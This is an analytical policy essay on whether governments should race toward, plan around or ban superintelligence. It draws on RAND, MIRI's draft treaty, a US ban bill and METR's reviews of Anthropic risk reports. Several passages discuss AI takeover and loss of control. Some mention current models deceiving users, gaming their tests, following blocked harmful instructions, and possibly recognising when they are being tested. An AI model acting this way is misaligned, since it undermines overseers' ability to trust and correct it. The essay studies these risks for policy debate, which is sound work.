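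It is less clear that diversion has happened. O'Shaughnessy's examples show companies steering the conversation towards future systems, but not that Congress would otherwise have dealt with present ones. Congress had failed to pass a general privacy law for many years before ChatGPT existed. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, when talk of superintelligence was already common, and the act has strict rules for everyday uses such as screening job applicants. Very little public money has moved either, since the main national AI programmes have no budget for building superintelligence. A better test would track hearings and bills on privacy and superintelligence through several surges of publicity. Attention to privacy should fall as attention to superintelligence rises if the two compete, but rise with it if publicity about AI makes legislators more interested in the whole field.

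A large programme to build superintelligence could still divert money in future, and its advocates would reply that the stakes are big enough to justify this. Suppose $1 billion of safety research lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about 8 billion people alive, this would save 8,000 lives on average, at $125,000 each. American regulators often accept costs of over $10 million to prevent one death, so the research would be good value. If it lowered the chance by only one in a billion, each life would cost $125 million and the money would do more good elsewhere.

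Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor object that estimates of AI risk are based on neither a record of similar events, as car insurance estimates are, nor a precise model, as poker odds are, and that they often differ by orders of magnitude. That is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, including the assumption that the risk is tiny.

The stakes in this example are also a reason to research safety, which is different from making superintelligence a goal. An advocate of building superintelligence has to appeal to its benefits, perhaps by saying that it would solve all the smaller problems anyway. Whether that justifies neglecting those problems depends on when superintelligence arrives. A government might cancel work on a program that spots crop disease because it expects superintelligence. Farmers would lose little if superintelligence arrived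 in three years, but much more if it took forty years and they had to farm without the program until then.

### One word for several aims

Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors argue that adopting AGI as the field's "north star" makes it harder to choose good research goals. They describe six "traps", which they define in fairly general terms. Although they are writing about AGI, they say people disagree about superintelligence for similar reasons, because the concept depends on political, social and ethical values.

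| Trap | What goes wrong | Whether it applies to superintelligence as a national goal |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People share a term and wrongly assume they share a goal | Yes: Meta means a personal assistant, DeepMind's researchers mean a machine that outperforms thousands of experts, and federal agencies mean AI in general |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts make badly designed experiments worse | Partly: it affects claims about how close a system is, but not computer-checked proofs |
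| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers present a choice about values as purely technical | Yes: someone has to decide which tasks count |
| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives, not merit, determine the goal | Probably: rivalry with China could make the goal popular whatever its merits |
| Generality debt | People rely on a flexible tool to postpone hard decisions | Yes, and more so: a machine that could do anything would let a government put off deciding what it was for |
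| Normalised exclusion | Affected communities and other disciplines have no say | Yes, especially if the programme is secret |

Disagreement about values would affect the design of a superintelligence, because engineers would have to settle whose instructions it follows, what it refuses to do and who can switch it off. A general who wants a weapon and a doctor who wants a cure for dementia could both vote for the programme and only later find that they wanted different machines. A shared goal can survive such disagreement when one design suits everyone, as it did with the moon landing, which Americans supported for reasons including prestige, science and jobs in their own states.

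The charge that a single goal narrows research is harder to prove. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the field neglected neural networks for decades while industry invested in expert systems, which follow rules written by people. But this happened long before AGI became a fashionable target, so fashion can narrow a field that has no single goal. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an analysis of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. AI researchers might therefore crowd around one method even without an agreed goal. Government funding through a national programme could make the crowding worse.

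Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take seriously the argument that people could keep the goal and define it better. They credit Morris and colleagues' *Levels of AGI* with separating disagreements that others had confused, and admit that they cannot rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. They reply that people usually want AGI as a goal because it gives the whole field a single vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They add that the word "intelligence" will encourage hype however carefully researchers define it.

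They are less convincing when they suggest a replacement. If the field must have one overall goal, they want it to be "the support and benefit of human beings". That is vaguer than AGI, and people who disagree about nearly everything could endorse it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would rely on open, democratic processes to settle what it means, but a government could define superintelligence the same way. Their main recommendation, to have many specific goals, does not have this weakness.

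*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) adds the political objection that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. If the public accepts both claims, the only decision left to it is how much to help.

### Laboratory progress and social change

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policy should not focus on laboratory breakthroughs. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products, their adoption by individual users, and their spread through society. Each stage has its own speed limits. Electric generators had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned the buildings and reorganised the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used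 generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

The stages explain why faster research might change less than people expect. Suppose a new kind of medical AI takes two years to invent, three to turn into a product and 15 to spread through hospitals. Doubling the speed of invention would cut the total from 20 years to 19, and instant invention would cut it only to 18. A country that reached superintelligence a year before its rival might therefore gain very little if the rival was better at getting people to use AI.

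Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the comparison between human and machine intelligence that the word "superintelligence" implies. They think what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that people have always increased their power with tools. Modern humans are in this sense "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology, although their brains are much the same. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. Comparing AI with people who use it makes sense as long as the people still contribute something, but in chess, as they acknowledge, a human partner can hardly do better than accept the machine's move.

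Because they think most of AI's effects come from its use, they favour resilience (a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover) over nonproliferation (keeping powerful AI in few hands). They expect nonproliferation to concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone more exposed if it fails. They admit that making powerful AI widely available might help society cope with ordinary AI but could also release an uncontrollable superintelligence.

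### The argument after 2026

AI improved much faster in 2025 and 2026 than most people had forecast. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and anyone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have predicted well.

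Research may also have sped up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of that year.

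In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) replies that METR measured the automation of AI research, which is only the first half of that forecast. An AI that was excellent at improving AI could still lack data about medicine, management or law, and might have to collect it slowly. This seems right. A doubling also shows only that progress has sped up, not that each improvement will bring the next one sooner.

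None of this directly refutes *AI as Normal Technology*, because Narayanan and Kapoor said their argument would hold however fast AI methods improved. Their prediction that AI would far surpass people at relatively few real tasks now looks the weakest, because AI has recently produced mathematical proofs and discovered software flaws. They also predict, more specifically, that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They base this partly on the role of chance in those tasks. Chance plays no role in mathematics, so the proofs do not test these predictions.

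Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified or qualified their thesis that AI is a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they stress that slow diffusion protects jobs but not security, because an attacker can do harm without first retraining a workforce or redesigning a factory. In a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defends the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as self-improving AI. That is a considerable qualification, since advocates of a race expect such a discontinuity. Narayanan still denies that any laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

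Advocates of a race also answer that the original essay explicitly leaves out military AI, and their main concern is a rival's armed forces. Armies can be slow to adopt new weapons too, but a cyberattack needs few new factories and no customers. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the civilian case as well, denying that advanced AI will be slow to spread or that progress has strict speed limits. The speed of adoption may depend largely on who is adopting AI. A hospital may take 15 years to reorganise around it, but a new company that relied on AI from the start would have nothing to reorganise, although it would still need regulators' approval.

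Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates what believers in imminent superintelligence claim about direction (AI will help to build better AI, surpass people and transform society) from what they claim about how fast and how far this will go. The evidence from 2026 supports the claims about direction more than those about speed. A government that accepts the direction but doubts the speed can still conclude that following the advice in *AI as Normal Technology* is better than racing to build superintelligence.

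The case for resilience holds even if Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that AI is a normal technology. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that their policy conclusions may be correct because AI is *not* normal, which makes strong defences more urgent. A paper from RAND, an American research organisation, likewise finds that resilience matters more as AI risks become more severe. This reasoning supports measures such as protecting power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA, but not releasing the most powerful models for anyone to download, which could be disastrous if those models were hard to control.

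Resilience needs competent government, and this is its practical weakness. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their 2026 essay that American efforts have been underwhelming. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and schools, hospitals and small towns have to repair their own systems. Ordering a few companies to restrict their models is much easier, but Kapoor and Narayanan expect such restrictions to delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months, because competitors catch up quickly.

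### Targets for uses and abilities

A government that gave up superintelligence as a goal could set targets for particular uses of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program from the software company Epic that was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs had been whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its accuracy in testing came partly from cases that doctors had already recognized.

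A good application target would test for this kind of failure. For example, a health ministry could aim to detect 90% of sepsis cases in 100 ordinary hospitals by 2030, with no more than three false alarms for each case found. Officials could check the result, patients would benefit whether or not AI became superintelligent, and only systems in use at hospitals would count toward the target.

Targets that set an ability as the goal are more flexible. A government might pay for an AI that can find and repair 95% of the serious flaws planted in a copy of a hospital's network, without specifying who will use it. Such a target suits research with many possible uses, but tasks that are easy to score tend to be the least like real work. Planted flaws, for example, may be easier to find than real ones. The system could also help attackers, so the target would need rules about access.

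Neither kind of target removes disagreement about values. Somebody still has to decide whether sepsis matters more than dementia, or how many false alarms are acceptable. But doctors, patients and taxpayers can understand and argue about these choices, and losing one of the arguments does not commit anybody to a single vision of the future.

### Paying to keep options open

RAND's 2026 "Freedom of Action" strategy avoids naming superintelligence as something to build or to prevent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises the RAND paper. It recommends spending money now so that the United States can still choose its course later, because nobody knows which course will turn out to be best. RAND identifies five main uncertainties:

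- how close AI is to being so dangerous that the risks outweigh the benefits
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist stably
- whether countries can agree to hold back
- whether one country can gain a decisive lead
- whether a country can suppress AI programmes at home or abroad

Different answers favour very different strategies. The paper describes seven, including American dominance, joint development with China, a verified global halt, and fortified settlements for survivors if everything else fails. Freedom of Action is meant to prepare for this whole range. It would fund AI safety research, tools to verify possible agreements, reformed security agencies, and emergency plans that officials could use in a crisis.

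This approach requires much less precise forecasts than a race does. Suppose that the technology to verify an AI agreement costs $2 billion and takes five years to develop, and would be worth $30 billion if countries became willing to sign. Developing it is worthwhile if the chance that they become willing is above about 7%. Officials who cannot say whether that chance is 10% or 60% can still approve the spending, because both figures are above 7%. This partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that the probabilities have no firm basis.

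Other proposals share the idea. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, recommend "no-regret steps" as a foundation for any later strategy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, say their plan is meant to avoid disaster during the race, not to win it or slow it down. *Radical Optionality* starts from the premises that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years and that its capabilities are deeply uncertain.

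| Approach | Vagueness | Diversion | False unity | Wrong model of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application targets | Avoids it | Avoids it for present needs, but may neglect rare disasters | Mostly avoids it, because the choices are visible | Avoids it, since only use counts |
| Ability targets | Avoids it if the test resembles real work | Depends on the ability | Partly | Does not avoid it unless someone also pays for adoption |
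| Freedom of Action | Only its parts are testable | Partly, since safety and resilience help with present harms too | Partly: it lists rival strategies but assumes that American advantage is desirable | Mostly avoids it, because it allows for both slow and fast change |

The biggest problem with Freedom of Action is that it is vague. A government can always buy another option, and no auditor could confirm that it had enough freedom. Congress could instead ask narrower questions, such as whether inspectors can tell within a week if a data centre is training a model above an agreed size.

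Some options also conflict. If the United States built enormous data centres to keep dominance possible, China would have less reason to believe that the United States was interested in a halt. Other options expire, since an agreement to limit automated AI research would be much harder to reach after several companies had automated their research. Officials would therefore have to give up some options before the uncertainties were resolved, and the strategy offers less help in deciding which ones. Clark thinks the current American approach is already close to pure acceleration, like spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

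A government could combine the approaches by spending most of its AI budget on application targets and putting a smaller amount into a fund for keeping options open. It would need the fund because it could meet every target, including the one for sepsis, and still have no plan for what to do if a company announced that it had built a superintelligence.

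## The case for making prevention the goal

Some people want governments to make sure that no company can announce a superintelligence, at least for now. Their argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can yet show that a superintelligence would stay under human direction.
2. If it did not, the damage could be irreversible and might include human extinction.
3. Companies will not stop trying to build one unless their competitors stop too.
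4. States should therefore forbid it, either permanently or until somebody can show that it is safe.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premises that a ban would work and that its harms would be smaller than the danger it removed. The word "yet" limits the argument to a temporary ban. If the only problem is that nobody can show control so far, the ban should end when somebody can. A permanent ban needs a further reason, such as a belief that nobody will ever be able to show control, or that people should not want a superintelligence even if they could control it.

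### Three kinds of ban

The shortest proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter of October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will keep the technology safe and under control. It has gathered more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates, the two most-cited scientists of all time, religious leaders and politicians of left and right among the signatories. The letter doesn't specify who would impose the prohibition, who would judge the consensus or what would happen to violators, which probably made it easier for such different people to sign.

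The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders published a book in 2025 called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has tried to fill in those details. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, which would form the first executive council. The coalition would sort training runs by the number of operations they use:

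- Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, nobody could train a model.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, developers would need approval and inspectors would monitor the work.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup>, anyone could train a model freely.

The upper limit on computation is a hundredth of the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the limit to train. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

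To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. If each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and averages 40% of that rate, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one.

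Better algorithms would soon undermine these numbers, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research. If the computation needed for a given result keeps falling by two-thirds each year, in five years 16 chips will be able to do what takes about 3,900 today. They also cite an estimate that a single discovery, the transformer design behind today's language models, saved about two years of ordinary progress at once. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the forbidden research.

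The restrictions might last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting them include years of successful research on alignment (making AI pursue the aims its developers intend), agreement that the resulting methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI within the United States until the new department had set its rules, so an administration could end the pause early by issuing weak rules, or prolong it by leaving the department unstaffed. The summary by Sanders and Casar gives no condition for lifting the separate ban on superintelligence, so Congress would have to repeal it. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad.

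| | Statement | MIRI's draft agreement | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it would apply | Not specified | Worldwide, starting with the United States and China | United States |
| Main restriction | Developing superintelligence | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Superintelligence permanently, other advanced AI temporarily |
| Means of checking | Not specified | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews, intelligence | A new federal department |
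| Penalties | Not specified | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Up to 20 years in prison; the "corporate death penalty" |
| End of the restriction | Scientific consensus and public support | Proven alignment methods, controls on misuse, a monitored project | New rules end the pause; only repeal ends the ban |

The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Democrats have since won both houses and take control in January 2027, which improves its prospects. But President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight and could veto it, and many Democrats may prefer a milder bill. The issue does not divide neatly along party lines. A week before he unveiled the bill, Sanders attended a conference on AI alongside Republicans including Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser.

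### What METR found at Anthropic

The best recent evidence for the first premise comes from METR, the evaluation group. Anthropic had concluded that the models it had in July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

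Limited ability cannot be a reason to consider a superintelligence safe. If the models of July 2026 were safe mainly because they were not capable enough to do great harm, each improvement in capability removes some of that safety, and better alignment methods have to replace it. The review shows that one of the leading companies could not convincingly rule out even its existing systems turning against people, though it does not show that more capable models would do so.

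Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) itself lists some of the weak points. The company's models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and might recognise more often than expected that they are being tested. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, says that the company had raised its rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low".

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much more access for its next reviews. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. This time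 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the details could help other developers. That may be true, but the redactions mean that outsiders largely have to trust METR's judgement.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) had already argued that they shouldn't. Some of METR's staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, the group shares a building with some of them, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. METR's later criticism of Anthropic suggests that it is willing to publish unwelcome findings, but it has no power to stop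 a training run.

### Why companies keep going

Scher and colleagues collect warnings from the people building the technology. Amodei has put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2015 that superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would go on without him.

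Some employees of AI companies support a law that threatens their jobs. Their support is harder to explain as advertising, which is how critics sometimes dismiss such warnings, since a dangerous product sounds like a powerful one. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, both endorsed Sanders and Casar's bill. Scholz called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. Fortune reports that several other current employees signed too. These employees may be far more worried than most of their colleagues, so their support shows that some informed people hold this view but doesn't show how many.

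The companies' conduct supports the third premise better than their warnings do. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts an exchange between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin complained that Anthropic's latest safety policy had dropped its commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that Anthropic can push other companies to behave responsibly far more effectively when it is at the frontier. On that reasoning, a company that stopped alone would lose the influence that justified joining the race.

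A joint slowdown would avoid that problem. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed that every leading company admit outside evaluators so that others could verify its promises. But the same month, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that the industry was divided over a coordinated slowdown. Companies might coordinate voluntarily, but one large company could undo the effort by refusing to join. A law could bind that company too.

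### Handing over control on purpose

A superintelligence could also end human control without disobeying anyone, if people chose to let it make decisions for them. In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Their usual example is the self-driving car. Once statistics show that it is safer than a human driver, people have good reason to drive less. Amodei had said in February that people would want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI, although he has also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if AI would make them better.

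Rivals objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will. He argued that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*) and accused other AI leaders of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

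The dispute is poor evidence of what any company plans. Axios relied on anonymous accounts of discussions inside Anthropic, and Wang and Altman compete with the company while pursuing superintelligence themselves. The dispute is more useful for showing a gap in the argument about control. People could keep the ability to switch off an AI and still have almost nothing left to decide. A hospital might let AI choose drug doses because it makes fewer mistakes than doctors. A health ministry might then let it divide the budget between hospitals, and a cabinet might let it divide the national budget between ministries. Each step could look sensible, but a good record on doses cannot settle whether roads matter more than schools.

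A test of whether a machine is controllable would miss this. The Statement's second condition, public support, might catch it, but only if people knew in advance which decisions they would be giving up.

Amodei came closer to supporting a limit when he warned that AI may need limits on recursive self-improvement, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Casar's proposed narrower ban also targets recursive self-improvement.

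### What the public wants

Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the Future of Life Institute's own polling, 64% of people agreed with the Statement, 5% supported the status quo, and 31% did neither. Chance cannot explain the 59-point gap, since even a random sample of 500 people would put each figure within about four points of the truth. The wording is a bigger concern. The Statement is easy to agree with because few people would say that a company should build something before anyone knows it is safe. A question about imprisoning programmers, or about forgoing new medicines for twenty years, might well get a different answer.

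The poll also doesn't measure how much people care. Americans have grown more worried about AI's environmental effects, according to the Associated Press, and a voter who dislikes a local data centre may support a ban for that reason alone. Still, the result makes it hard to claim that the public supports a race, because only a very unusual bias in the wording could turn a majority for racing into 5%.

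### Banning something nobody has defined

A criminal ban needs a clear boundary, and superintelligence doesn't have one. MIRI's draft avoids the problem by requiring inspectors only to measure how much computation went into a system, not to decide whether it is superintelligent. This makes the rule clear but much broader than its purpose. A large model that only predicts the weather could exceed the limit, though Scher and colleagues want exceptions for safe, specialised uses.

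The limit is also a guess, because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and they set the number low because setting it too high could be disastrous. Legislators who are confident that today's models are safe could choose a higher number and keep the rest of the scheme. The objection therefore counts heavily against Sanders and Casar's definition, which could send someone to prison for misjudging what it covers, but much less against bans in general.

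### Whether scientists could agree without building it

The Statement's first condition may be impossible to meet. If scientists need to observe a superintelligence before they can agree that it is safe, a ban that lasts until they agree would never end.

Engineers can approve a bridge before anyone drives across it because their theories have passed many tests on other bridges. Alignment researchers would need something similar, such as a method that had worked on every model so far and an explanation of why greater ability should not break it. Existing models would give them plenty to study, but under MIRI's limits they could not train larger ones. They would eventually have to extrapolate from one generation to the next without being able to check whether the method still worked.

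A monitored development project, which Scher and colleagues list among the conditions for lifting the ban, would partly solve this. Scientists could approve one modest increase in ability, test the result and then consider the next. They would need to agree on each step rather than on the finished machine. They would still have to decide how much dissent to tolerate. If 80% of researchers were satisfied and 20% expected extinction, many people would not call that a consensus.

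Some researchers hope that AI will do the alignment work, so that a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGIs may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones may not be trustworthy. Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers somewhat weakens the first worry, but only for problems where results can be checked against known answers.

### Cheating

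Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody restrained other countries, the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up. A domestic ban like Sanders and Casar's would therefore gain little time unless its diplomatic provisions succeeded.

AI chips are easier to track than software because only a few companies make them and training a frontier model takes thousands. But a small share of the world's chips can be enough to train one. Suppose the world had ten million H100s and inspectors found 99% of them. Anyone who gathered the missing 100,000 in one place could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about seven hours and 10<sup>26</sup> in about a month. Such a site would use roughly as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, so satellites or power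 companies might well notice it. Several smaller sites would be harder to find.

A country could also cheat openly. With a million chips in monitored data centres, it could expel the inspectors and complete a run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in about a month. Scher and colleagues considered requiring countries to destroy their chips, after which such a run might take a decade or more, but chose to preserve the use of existing AI. They rely on sanctions and, as a last resort, on disrupting the project, which carries the same risk of war as deterrence by sabotage.

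The delay since 2025 has made their plan harder to carry out. The plan mainly controls training, and they warned that governments would also have to control the *use* of AI if somebody had already trained a system that could substantially automate AI research. METR's November finding suggests that companies are close to training such a system, if they have not already done so. To control use, inspectors would have to determine what a running model was working on, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

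### The price of waiting

A ban would also postpone whatever good a superintelligence might do. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation about delay, that it could prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million deaths on average. Even a ban that removed this risk completely would, after about 13 years, have allowed more deaths than it prevented. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and want the option of waiting for decades, which on these assumptions would be too long.

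But these assumptions are very generous to superintelligence. If it could prevent only a quarter of deaths, the break-even point would move to about 53 years. Extinction would also prevent every future generation from living, and anyone who gives those lives much weight will accept a far longer delay. During a delay, people could still use existing AI and specialised systems for work such as drug discovery. The calculation does count against a permanent ban, because once somebody had solved the control problem, a ban would keep withholding the benefits of superintelligence while the only risks it still prevented would be misuse and a loss of human agency.

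### Power in the enforcing state

Enforcement would give governments power over who may use large numbers of chips and what scientists may study. Scher and colleagues admit that a state could abuse this power, but think the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its orders, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and joint international control as safeguards.

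Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is near. If it is fifty years away, people would live under the surveillance for decades before the danger existed. Other countries might also object to a two-member council that could decide how much computing they were allowed. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once they understand the risks, and would offer them security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure. But Brazil or India could reasonably want a vote as well.

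### Whether the danger is overstated

Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Narayanan and Kapoor object that estimates of AI risk have no firm basis, and their objection applies to the 10% figure too. Scher and colleagues also point out that current models deceive users, exploit flaws in their tests and follow harmful instructions that their developers tried to block. These faults show that training is unreliable, but not that a more capable model would try to take power.

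If superintelligence is impossible, banning it in the Statement's terms would do no harm, but a limit on computation would still stop ordinary progress. The case for a strict limit therefore depends on superintelligence being a real prospect while the limit is in force.

The case for banning superintelligence does not require confidence that disaster is likely. People forbid many things that would probably turn out fine, such as flying a passenger plane that has not passed its inspections, and they are most careful when they could not recover from a mistake. But a ban also has to reduce the risk, and one that only cautious countries obeyed could increase it by leaving the work to the least cautious.

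### What a ban shares with a building programme

People who want to forbid superintelligence and people who want their country to build it first agree that it is feasible, that whoever controlled it could dominate everyone else, and that companies should not decide the matter alone. Harris and Harris, who propose an American project, even accept that superintelligence may be impossible to control. Both groups would reject Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology.

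Supporters of a race and supporters of a ban disagree mainly about what a rival would do. Supporters of a race expect China to build superintelligence whatever it promises, while supporters of a ban think China would stop if it understood the danger and could verify that the United States had stopped too. They also disagree about how bad losing control would be compared with coming second. In the earlier example, a country that raced alone with a 10% chance of losing control expected to gain 8 points. If other countries could impose sanctions that reduced this by 10 points, it would expect to lose 2, and each country would prefer to hold back as long as the other did. An enforceable ban can therefore appeal even to a government that would otherwise race.

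Much of the early work is the same whether a government wants to prevent superintelligence or stay ahead in building it. Either way, it needs to know where the chips are, and a stolen model could defeat its plan. MIRI's ban might even end in a building programme, since one of its conditions for lifting the restrictions is a development project under global monitoring. China would then be a partner in the project rather than the rival that motivates it.
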